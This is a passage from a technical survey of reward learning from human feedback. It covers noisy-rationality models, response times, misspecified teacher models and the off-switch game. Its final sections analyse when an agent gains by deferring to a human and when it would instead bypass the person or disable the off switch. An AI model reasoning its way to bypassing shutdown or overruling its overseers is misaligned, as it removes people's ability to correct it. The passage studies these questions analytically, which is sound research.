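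The theorem about β is consistent with the grid-world results. The grid-world agent had only five pieces of feedback, and its candidate reward functions all had the same overall size, so it couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward.

Rescaling also distorts the agent's estimate of the value of asking. Suppose the true β is 0.22 and the stakes are 10, but the agent assumes β = 0.44 and so infers from many answers that the stakes are 5. It predicts the teacher's mistakes correctly and would choose the right option, but it values the running example's question at 1.5 instead of 3. If a question is worth asking only when its value exceeds 2, the agent wrongly decides not to ask.

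*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that estimates the ratios between several teachers' values of β, assuming they share a utility function. If one teacher picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time and another picks it 88 per cent of the time, their log-odds are about 1 and 2, so the second teacher's β is twice the first's. The agent can use this ratio to decide whose answers to trust more, but not whether asking either teacher is worthwhile.

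Money can supply a scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers options with known payments. Because β multiplies an amount the agent knows, the agent can estimate β from how strongly the payment affects the choice. In the flight example, the agent has to distinguish a teacher with a β of 0.5 and a difference of 1 from one with a β of 0.05 and a difference of 10. If it adds 4 to the price of flight A and asks again, she chooses A 18 per cent of the time in the first case and 57 per cent in the second. This assumes that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to her, and that she is as reliable when weighing prices as when comparing flights.

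### Response times

People usually take longer over close decisions, so the time a teacher takes is further evidence about how much the options differ. Most methods that use it rely on the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, evidence for one option or the other builds up at a rate *v*, the difference in utility, with random noise added. The teacher decides when the evidence reaches a boundary at +*a* or −*a*. A higher boundary means that she is more cautious, and so slower but more accurate. The model gives

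P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

Average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is logistic choice with β = 2*a*. From choices alone, the agent can learn only the product *av*. But if it codes the two choices as +1 and −1, the average choice is tanh(*av*), and dividing that by the average decision time gives *v*/*a*. The agent can then use the product and the ratio to solve for *v* and *a* separately. In the flight example, the two possible teachers make identical choices, but the one with β = 0.5 takes 100 times as long to decide.

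Measuring the strength of a teacher's preferences from her response times requires assuming that the noise in her judgement has a known size, the same for everyone. If one teacher's utilities, noise and decision boundary (the amount of evidence she needs before choosing) are all twice as large as another's, the two make the same choices in the same time. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a version of the model in which evidence builds up at a rate of β times the difference in utility, which again leaves the scale of the utilities unknown. Response times can separate a cautious teacher from one with strong preferences, but they measure the strength of those preferences only relative to the noise in her judgement.

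Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices hardly vary, but they skip some products faster than others. The paper fitted the drift-diffusion model to three existing datasets of people's choices and response times, then simulated their answers. Agents that used both choices and response times found the best option more often than agents that used choices alone.

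The method assumes the agent knows how long a person takes to read the question before she starts to decide, although using the total time worked about as well in the simulations. It also needs people to pay attention, which crowd workers may not do.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to neural reward models. They treat the boundary as known, and show that if it isn't, the agent learns the reward divided by the boundary. That is enough to rank options but not to tell whether a gain is large enough to justify asking. They also note that reading time may depend on the text, which makes the method harder to use with language models because a long reply could make a choice look difficult. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that response times let a model adapt to new people when choices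 alone would not, but it fixes the boundary in advance.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the boundary from the response times. Very quick decisions are mostly due to noise, so how rare they are depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. The method can then recover the average preference of many anonymous people who want different things, even if each answers only once. Because it assumes that they all share the same boundary, which amounts to giving them all the same β, it can't show which of them is more reliable. The researchers say that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, but that recording them would be easy.

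A single response time is weak evidence of how much two options differ. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measured response times in a perceptual task where the experimenter knew the true difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when there was no difference and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each choice provided 0.33 bits about which option was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Each response time provided 0.035 bits about the size, so an agent would need at least 29 response times to learn one bit about it.

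## When the teacher's errors are not random

In most of the calculations so far, each answer has its own independent chance of being wrong. Asking again then helps, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose the teacher in the running example errs 20 per cent of the time, so one answer is worth 4 − 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. If the agent asks three times and follows the majority, it picks the better option with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the three answers are worth 8.96 − 6 = 2.96.

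But a teacher who misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again. If she always repeats her first answer, three answers are worth 2.0, the same as one. Suppose each question reduces the payoff by 0.3. An agent that assumes independent errors expects a net gain of 2.06 from asking three times and 1.7 from asking once, so it asks three times. It actually gains 1.1. After hearing "B" three times, it is also 98 per cent sure that B is better, when it should be 73 per cent sure.

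### What the agent ends up believing

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (1966), the statistician Robert Berk worked out where a belief goes when no hypothesis fits the data exactly. As independent answers accumulate, the belief concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions come closest to the true frequencies. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

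Mismatch(u) = Σ P(answer) × log [P(answer) / P(answer | u)]

Here P(answer) is how often the teacher gives each answer, and P(answer | *u*) is how often the agent's model predicts she would. The true utility function has a mismatch of zero if the model is correct, but some other function may have the lowest mismatch if the model is wrong.

Suppose B is better for the teacher, but the agent always lists A first and she favours the first option, so she says "A" 60 per cent of the time. The agent assumes that her errors are independent and occur 10 per cent of the time. It would therefore expect her to say "A" 90 per cent of the time if A were better and 10 per cent if B were better. The mismatch between her answers and the agent's expectations, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.31 nats if A is better and 0.75 if B is better, so the agent becomes certain that A is better as answers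 accumulate.

After only ten answers, six of them "A", the agent is 99.2 per cent sure of A. No single answer could change its choice, so it calculates that one more question is worth nothing and that three more together are worth only 0.05, although switching to B would gain 10. These estimates are so low because they are based on the agent's mistaken belief. For the same reason, the agent may see no point in deferring to the teacher.

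If she said "A" exactly half the time, both hypotheses would fit equally badly, and the belief would never stop swinging between near-certainty in A and near-certainty in B.

### Options the teacher never noticed

An agent can misread a teacher's choice because it is wrong about which options the teacher was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

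Suppose the robot starts at 50–50 between her valuing the plain pack by 4 more and valuing the flashy one by 4 more, with β = 1. One purchase of the flashy pack shifts the odds toward the flashy one by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and a second brings them to about 3,000 to 1. But she would have bought the flashy pack whatever she preferred, so neither purchase is evidence of her preference.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan tested five kinds of mistake a robot can make about a teacher's options. A simulated teacher demonstrated a route across a grid with lava. She always chose the best route in her own set, but the robot assumed she was choosing from a different set. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

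| Where the best route was | The set the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Smaller than hers | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Larger than hers | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Overlapping with hers | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Larger than hers | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Overlapping with hers | 2.059 |

The last case is the worst because her choice can be the worst route in the set the robot assumes. In one run, she had to choose between two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she had passed over several shorter routes with less lava, and inferred that she preferred long routes through lava. The average loss of 2.059 is imprecise because it comes from 24 cases, in which the median loss was zero and the largest was 24.7.

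The first two averages are equal in size and opposite in sign, and a theorem explains why. If the teacher would choose the same route from either of two sets, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, then whatever the robot loses in one case it gains in the other, so the expected loss is zero. Real mistakes are probably less balanced, since designers can more easily list options that people overlook than think of options nobody told them about.

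Freedman, Shah and Dragan suggest assuming, when in doubt, that the teacher chose from a large set of options, because a large set will probably contain something worse than the teacher's choice. This avoids the worst case, but the robot can still do badly. In a separate test, the teacher considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Including that route lowered the robot's reward by 0.666.

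### Acting and teaching

A person who knows a robot is watching may choose her actions to inform it, as the paperclip maker did in the first section. Milli and Dragan (2019) call such a person *pedagogic*, and call a person who simply acts on her preferences *literal*. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, they ask which a robot should assume when it doesn't know which kind of person it is observing.

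Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and thinks yes and no equally likely. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Both take the pavement if the grass is forbidden. The robot sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to two thirds. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden and has no reason to ask. When she is actually literal and the grass is allowed, a robot that assumes she is pedagogic will wrongly reach this conclusion half the time.

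Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming that a person is literal is never worse than wrongly assuming that she is pedagogic. A robot that assumes a literal person does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person's teaching improves on literal behaviour for exactly that robot. With a literal person, that robot has the correct model, so it does at least as well as a robot that assumes she is pedagogic.

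They then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people on a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. In half the conditions people were asked only to score points, and in the others they were told that a learner would see their demonstration. The literal model fit better for 89.7 per cent of the first group, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. The robot that assumed literal behaviour identified the safe colours more accurately for both groups, although the difference for people who were teaching was not statistically significant.

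The mixture of literal and pedagogic people explains only part of this. In simulations where 70 per cent of people were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent. That would still have left it ahead, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways.

Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help either. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which one model makes nine observed demonstrations four times as probable as another does, yet leads to worse guesses about the rewards behind them. The true rewards get a joint probability of 0.125 with the better predictor and 0.148 with the worse one. (The paper prints a figure equal to 0.099 for the worse predictor, which is inconsistent with its own tables.) The worse predictor leads to better guesses because its error happens to offset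 an error in the agent's prior.

### Biased planning

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who plan badly in consistent ways, for example by being short-sighted, optimistic or too confident of controlling random events. A robot that treated them as Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, sometimes gave the true rewards a lower probability after watching the people than before.

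For example, the driver from the second section can turn left to earn 10 two steps from now or turn right to earn 7 at once. If her discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the left turn is worth only 2.5 to her when she decides, and with β = 1 she turns right 98.9 per cent of the time. An agent that knows the reward on the right but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain this frequency exactly by setting the reward on the left to 3.1 instead of 10. More demonstrations of the same choice will not correct this estimate.

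An agent that knows she is short-sighted but gets the amount slightly wrong does better. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.6, it estimates the reward on the left at 6.9. Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right type of bias often beat the Boltzmann model, even when the strength of the bias was wrong. It also helped to model a short-sighted person with a slightly different form of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting instead of a fixed horizon.

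If the robot knows the bias exactly, a biased person can be more informative than a rational one. In a merging task with simulated drivers and four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 1.0 bit out of a possible 2, while those who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing. The far-sighted drivers all merged in much the same way, but the short-sighted ones revealed their preferences because they left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The robot also drove better on the rewards it inferred from the short-sighted drivers, scoring 0.94 on a normalized measure of reward, compared with 0.86 after learning from the far-sighted ones.

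### Answers without a settled preference

A teacher may also answer without having a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or formed them on the spot from whatever the question's wording brought to mind. They looked for the same behaviour in two datasets used to study human feedback, both with ratings from 0 to 100.

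In the first dataset, PRISM, the same person's ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request was, and 35.7 per cent of 673 pairs differed by at least 15 points. The second figure overstates the inconsistency, because some of the paired requests differed in meaning. Among requests with the same meaning, 29 per cent of pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

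Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM. They judged that in 57 per cent the person had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 32 per cent the person seemed to have formed one on the spot, for example about whether a neutral reply on Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive. Most of the rest seemed to come from confusion about the task.

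The value of another answer depends on the cause. If the teacher has no preference, the agent has no better option to find and shouldn't ask. If the wording sways her, the same wording will probably sway her again, so repeating the question adds little, but rewording it could help. In the example at the start of this section, asking three versions of the question would be worth 2.96 instead of 2.0 if they led to independent mistakes.

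Pooling many annotators' ratings does not necessarily cancel these errors. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Part of the gap in ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts aren't necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators improves the resulting reward model.

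### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a bias

Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), prove that an agent cannot separate a teacher's biases from her preferences by observing her behaviour alone. If a teacher always says "A", she may prefer A and choose well, prefer B and always choose the worse option, or have no preference and say "A" out of habit. All three explanations predict the same answers in every case, so more answers won't help the agent tell them apart.

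The logistic formula has the same problem, because changing the sign of both β and the difference in utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A teacher with β = 0.22 who values A at 10 more than B chooses A with the same probability as a teacher with β = −0.22 who values B at 10 more than A.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as any that fit. "She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does" adds very few words to a description of her behaviour. An explanation that separates what she wants from her biases will usually add more. The agent therefore needs some assumption about people that does not come from their behaviour. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the teacher who always picks the worse option.

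### How wrong a model can be

With a positive β, the Boltzmann model can be badly wrong and still lead to good decisions. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, an agent with unlimited data learns a reward function that correctly identifies the best actions. The agent fits long-term values to how often she takes each action, so the most frequent action gets the highest value regardless of how often she makes each mistake. The proof assumes that the agent knows the environment and the discount factor and can consider any reward function.

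The fitted differences can still be far off. Suppose the agent assumes β = 0.22, but the teacher errs 10 per cent of the time whatever the stakes. The agent will always conclude that the options differ by 10. If the true difference is 1, it chooses correctly but values the question in the running example at 3 instead of 0.3. The short-sighted driver doesn't meet the condition, because she usually turns right even though left is better.

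Small errors in the discount factor can also cause large errors in the reward. For example, a reward function can include a bonus of 1,000 now and a penalty of 1,111 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9 these cancel, so they have no effect on behaviour. At 0.89 they leave a surplus of 11, which could outweigh the rest of the reward.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result applies when the possible actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations, one can construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the agent's model, but for whom the squared distance between the true reward parameters and the agent's estimate is more than half the maximum possible. She favours the exact actions the agent saw,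 but only if her preferences are very different from what those actions suggest. Her behaviour differs from the agent's model over such a narrow range of actions that the two are almost the same overall.

Few real people would behave like that. The optimistic result rules it out by requiring the log-probability of each action to curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount *c*, as the reward parameters vary. Then

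Expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch

where the mismatch is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. If the agent's model improves, this limit on the error falls in proportion.

The limit is tighter when *c* is larger. For a single logistic choice with β = 1, the curvature is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of choosing the first option. If the difference in utility can range from −1 to 1, *c* is about 0.2, and a mismatch of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.3. If the difference can range from −5 to 5, *c* falls below 0.007, and the same mismatch allows an error of up to 1.7. The result also assumes that only one reward function best fits the behaviour, which excludes bonuses and penalties that cancel.

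Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. People underestimated gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the agent models of the player ranging from near-optimal to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the agent inferred where the pad was. The agent had to learn only the pad's location, a single number, which is easier than learning what somebody wants.

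### The case for and against noisy rationality

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that noisily rational models are too simplistic, and that a model of the teacher should be personal, contextual and dynamic. The evidence above supports making it at least personal and contextual, since people asked to teach did so in different ways, and a change of wording moved one person's rating from 100 to 0.

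*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges such criticism but defends the Boltzmann model as useful in practice and cites the maximum-entropy argument for it. The results of Skalse and Abate and of Hong and colleagues strengthen the defence. Milli and Dragan's experiment shows that a simple model can beat a more elaborate one with real people. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the usual assumptions are plausible when one reply is clearly better than another.

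The defence is stronger for choosing an option, where the agent mainly needs the teacher to favour the better one, than for valuing a question. To value a question, the agent also needs to know how much worse the wrong choice would be and whether the teacher's next mistake will be independent of her last.

### Better models of the teacher

One fix is to model persistent mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions. In effect, the teacher picks one way of behaving at random, with better ones more likely, and sticks to it. An agent with this model can learn a person's habits over a short episode, and it won't treat her tenth identical mistake as new evidence. The model predicted people's behaviour better than ordinary Boltzmann rationality did. Laidlaw and Dragan expect it to improve reward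 learning too but did not test this, and Milli and Dragan's example shows that better prediction doesn't guarantee better reward learning.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, model a teacher who can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget how close it gets to people. Their model gives each feature *l* of a path its own rationality parameter:

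P(first path) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ Δₗ))

Here wₗ is how much she cares about the feature and Δₗ is the difference between the two paths on that feature. Suppose the first path is better by 2 for the laptop and worse by 3 for the people nearby. With β = 1 for both features, she would choose it 27 per cent of the time. If she isn't thinking about the people, she would choose it 88 per cent of the time, and an agent that assumes full attention will eventually conclude that she doesn't care about them. Setting β to zero for that feature stops the agent from drawing any conclusion about how much she cares about them.

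The robot first uses the demonstrations to work out which features the teacher taught well. It keeps what it learned about those, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant matter little. It then chooses comparisons by information gain, which now favours the neglected features. It can also tell her which features to focus on.

In simulations, discarding the misleading evidence raised the reward by 13.0 per cent after five questions compared with the standard method, and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved learning after ten questions, and they worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, in this study the researchers told the robot which features were neglected and told the participants which preferences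 to have.

The explanations also caused a problem. When people consider only one feature, the agent can't learn from their answers how to weigh it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant said she wasn't sure how much to prioritize the feature over other factors. If people keep weighing the other features, the agent's model of them is wrong again.

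A more detailed reward model does not remove the need for a better model of the teachers. Dong and colleagues show that when annotators want different things, describing the replies in more detail lets the reward model fit more of their answers but also exposes more preference cycles that no single score can fit. On three real datasets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best overall fit.

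### Keeping several models

An agent that doesn't know how its teacher errs can assign probabilities to several models of her errors. Suppose her error rate is 20 per cent, and the agent thinks it equally likely that her errors are independent or that she always repeats her first answer. Three answers are then worth (2.96 + 2.0)/2 = 2.48, so the second and third together add 0.48 instead of the 0.96 they would add if her errors were known to be independent. If asking the two extra questions reduces the agent's payoff by 0.6, an agent that assumes independence asks them and this one doesn't.

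Judging each question by the least favourable model is more cautious, but can be too cautious. If the teacher's error rate could be anywhere from 10 to 45 per cent, asking and following the answer could lose 0.5, so the agent would never ask, and would forgo a gain of 3 if the teacher was good. The agent could instead choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Its maximum regret is 0.5 if it asks and 3 if it doesn't, so it would ask.

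Berk's result still applies to an agent with several models of the teacher. If none of them is right, the agent's belief will settle on whichever combination of model and utility function best fits the teacher's feedback.

### Checking for misfit

An agent can sometimes tell that all its hypotheses are wrong. The teacher who was drawn to the first option said "A" in six of ten answers, but the agent expected either about nine or about one. Under the hypothesis that fits better, the probability of six or fewer was only 1.3 per cent. The probability of 30 or fewer out of 50 is below one in a million. An agent that checks this would stop trusting its 99 per cent confidence in A. Freedman, Shah and Dragan similarly recommend that a robot fall back on some safe behaviour if the teacher does something the robot thought impossible.

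Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on people's answers: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking different questions about the same value. Reversing the order would reveal a teacher who favours whichever option comes first. They argue that checking a small subset of questions would limit the extra effort, but say that nobody knows how much checking is enough. Repeating questions won't reveal a teacher who always interprets "helpful" in a way the agent doesn't expect, because her answers are consistent.

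A repeat test would not reveal the short-sighted driver's error either, so the agent has to vary the choice. If the reward on the left arrives after one step instead of two, it is worth 5 to her and she turns right 88 per cent of the time. The agent predicts 98.6 per cent, because it takes the reward to be 3.1 and her discount factor to be 0.9.

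## When the agent should let the human decide

An agent can ask its teacher for advice and remain free to ignore it, or it can give her the final decision. The agent never expects advice to do harm, because it can carry on as planned if the answer doesn't convince it. But it may expect harm from handing over the decision. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that an action is good, and its teacher errs 30 per cent of the time. Her advice is worth nothing to the agent, because it would act even if she objected. If she has the final say, the agent expects a 27 per cent chance that she will block a good action and only a 7 per cent chance that she will block a bad one.

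An off switch gives the human the final say, provided the agent leaves it working.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants to maximize a human's utility but does not know the utility *U* of an action it could take. The robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the off switch). It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

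A rational human permits the action exactly when *U* is positive, so the robot never does worse on average by waiting. Its incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Incentive = min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting rather than acting. Both are positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

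This works only because her choice depends on *U*. The robot would never do better by letting lightning decide whether to switch it off than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. A robot that is certain of *U* also gains nothing by waiting for a rational human, and expects to lose if she might err. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise find that the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. Their robot first learns her tastes from comparisons, such as between risottos with different amounts of butter.

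People are not always rational, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. To model a fallible human, they assume that she is Boltzmann-rational. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait is then

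Incentive = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

The slope is the rate at which the human's chance of permitting the action rises with *U*. She overrules the robot when she does the opposite of what it would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on *U*, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

Suppose μ is 2 and β is 0.22. If σ is 10, the incentive is 2.2, compared with 3.1 for a perfectly rational human. If σ is 2, the incentive drops to −0.6, compared with 0.2 for the rational human. The plots in *The Off-Switch Game* show the same pattern. When the robot is nearly certain and the human is unreliable, the robot acts if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. When μ is zero, the second term disappears, and the robot waits for any human whose choices are better than random.

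A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. This worked in a simulation where the robot received a noisy reading of each customer's preferences, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was correct. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced utility more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### The deference threshold

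A simpler case shows where the limit lies. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, switching off is worth 0, and the teacher wrongly permits or blocks the action with probability ε. Then

Value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

Value of deferring = 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

If *p* is above one half, deferring beats acting only when ε is below 1 − *p*.

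| Agent's confidence *p* | Acting | Deferring, ε = 10% | Deferring, ε = 30% | Deferring is better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 70% | 4 | 6 | 4 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 1% |

An agent that grows more confident loses its reason to defer. This is usually called the *problem of fully updated deference*. If its confidence is justified, the agent should act alone. But suppose it is right only 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 90 per cent sure, and the teacher errs 20 per cent of the time. If a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −10 and a blocked one 0, the agent calculates that acting is worth 8 and deferring 7. The true values are 4 and 5, so it acts when it should defer.

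Any penalty for asking lowers the confidence at which the agent should stop deferring. If asking and oversight carry a combined penalty of 1, an agent whose teacher errs 10 per cent of the time stops deferring at 80 per cent confidence instead of 90. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that chooses between acting and asking while the human chooses between trusting and overseeing it. The human can block an action only if the agent asks, which isolates the agent's reasons for deferring. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds separate penalties for asking and overseeing, and gives each side private information. When the agent acts without asking, it never observes whether the human would have intervened, so it learns nothing about her preferences from her choice.

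Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. At 60 per cent confidence, for example, following a source that is wrong 2 per cent of the time is worth 5.8, while deferring to a teacher who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the lack of such a source as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

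*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn our actual preferences. A designer can fix the first problem by building an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, but this does not address the second.

### Which mistakes matter

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch game to two probabilities, that the human prefers the action and that she chooses rationally. This is enough when the possible gain and loss are equal, but not otherwise. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for unequal stakes and for different error rates with good and bad actions. Deferring then beats acting when

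P(bad) × P(she blocks a bad action) × average harm > P(good) × P(she blocks a good action) × average benefit

(This follows from the calculation in their proof. The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in one term.)

If the agent is 90 per cent confident and a bad action would lose 50 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 10 to 36 per cent. So even a confident agent can have good reason to defer to a fairly unreliable person when the agent's rare mistakes would be severe.

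Whether the agent should defer also depends on which kind of mistake the teacher makes. If the stakes are equal and the agent is 90 per cent confident that its action is good, it should defer to a teacher who blocks half of the bad actions and 5 per cent of the good ones, but not to one who blocks all of the bad actions and 12 per cent of the good ones.

Wängberg and colleagues' model has only two options, so an irrational human's mistake always means choosing the worse one. This doesn't imply that she does so on purpose, though Benavoli and colleagues object that the model represents her as minimizing her own utility. A bigger problem is that the formula uses average benefits and harms, which assumes that her error rate doesn't depend on the stakes. It therefore undervalues deferring to a Boltzmann-rational teacher, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

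People may also err most in the cases where the agent would defer. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the system's advice least when it would help most. Suppose a teacher errs 2 per cent of the time on the easy four-fifths of cases and 42 per cent on the hard fifth. Her average error rate is 10 per cent, which would justify deferring when the agent is 60 per cent confident. But if the agent is that unsure only in the hard cases, it should act alone, because its 40 per cent chance of error is lower than her 42 per cent.

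Himmelreich concludes that decision makers who recognize this limitation should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. That would help only if the AI is more reliable than they are in those cases, and the AI's confidence is poor evidence of this if its model may be wrong.

### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that an assistant may do best by bypassing even a perfectly rational human.

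In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. All four combinations are equally likely. She knows the version but not the type of code, and the assistant knows the type of code but not the version. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
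|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant does better to run code for 1.0 immediately, since a mistake there loses only 1, and ask only about code for 2.0. She can then infer from a request which code the assistant has and avoid the crash that loses 5, which raises the average to 1.75.

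If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could permit only the code that works, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without loss. So the assistant can always defer to a human who is better informed in this sense, and never needs to defer to one who is less informed.

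Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user knows only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2, and the assistant does best by always asking. If she knows the full version number, always asking yields an average utility of 7/6, but running one type of code without asking yields 8/6. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send her more messages, can also make it defer less if the messages still can't convey everything it knows.

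The assistant bypasses the user only when doing so raises the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues say that avoiding shutdown for this reason may still be concerning, because the payoff function may not capture everything the user wants. They leave open whether such examples are common in practice. Their model assumes a single round and no penalty for asking.

### Obeying orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order each round and may carry it out or do something else. The robot uses the orders to infer what the human wants, then takes the action that looks best.

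If its model is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it should obey every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns her preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. Its advantage over blind obedience is eventually larger when she makes more mistakes, but takes longer to appear because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

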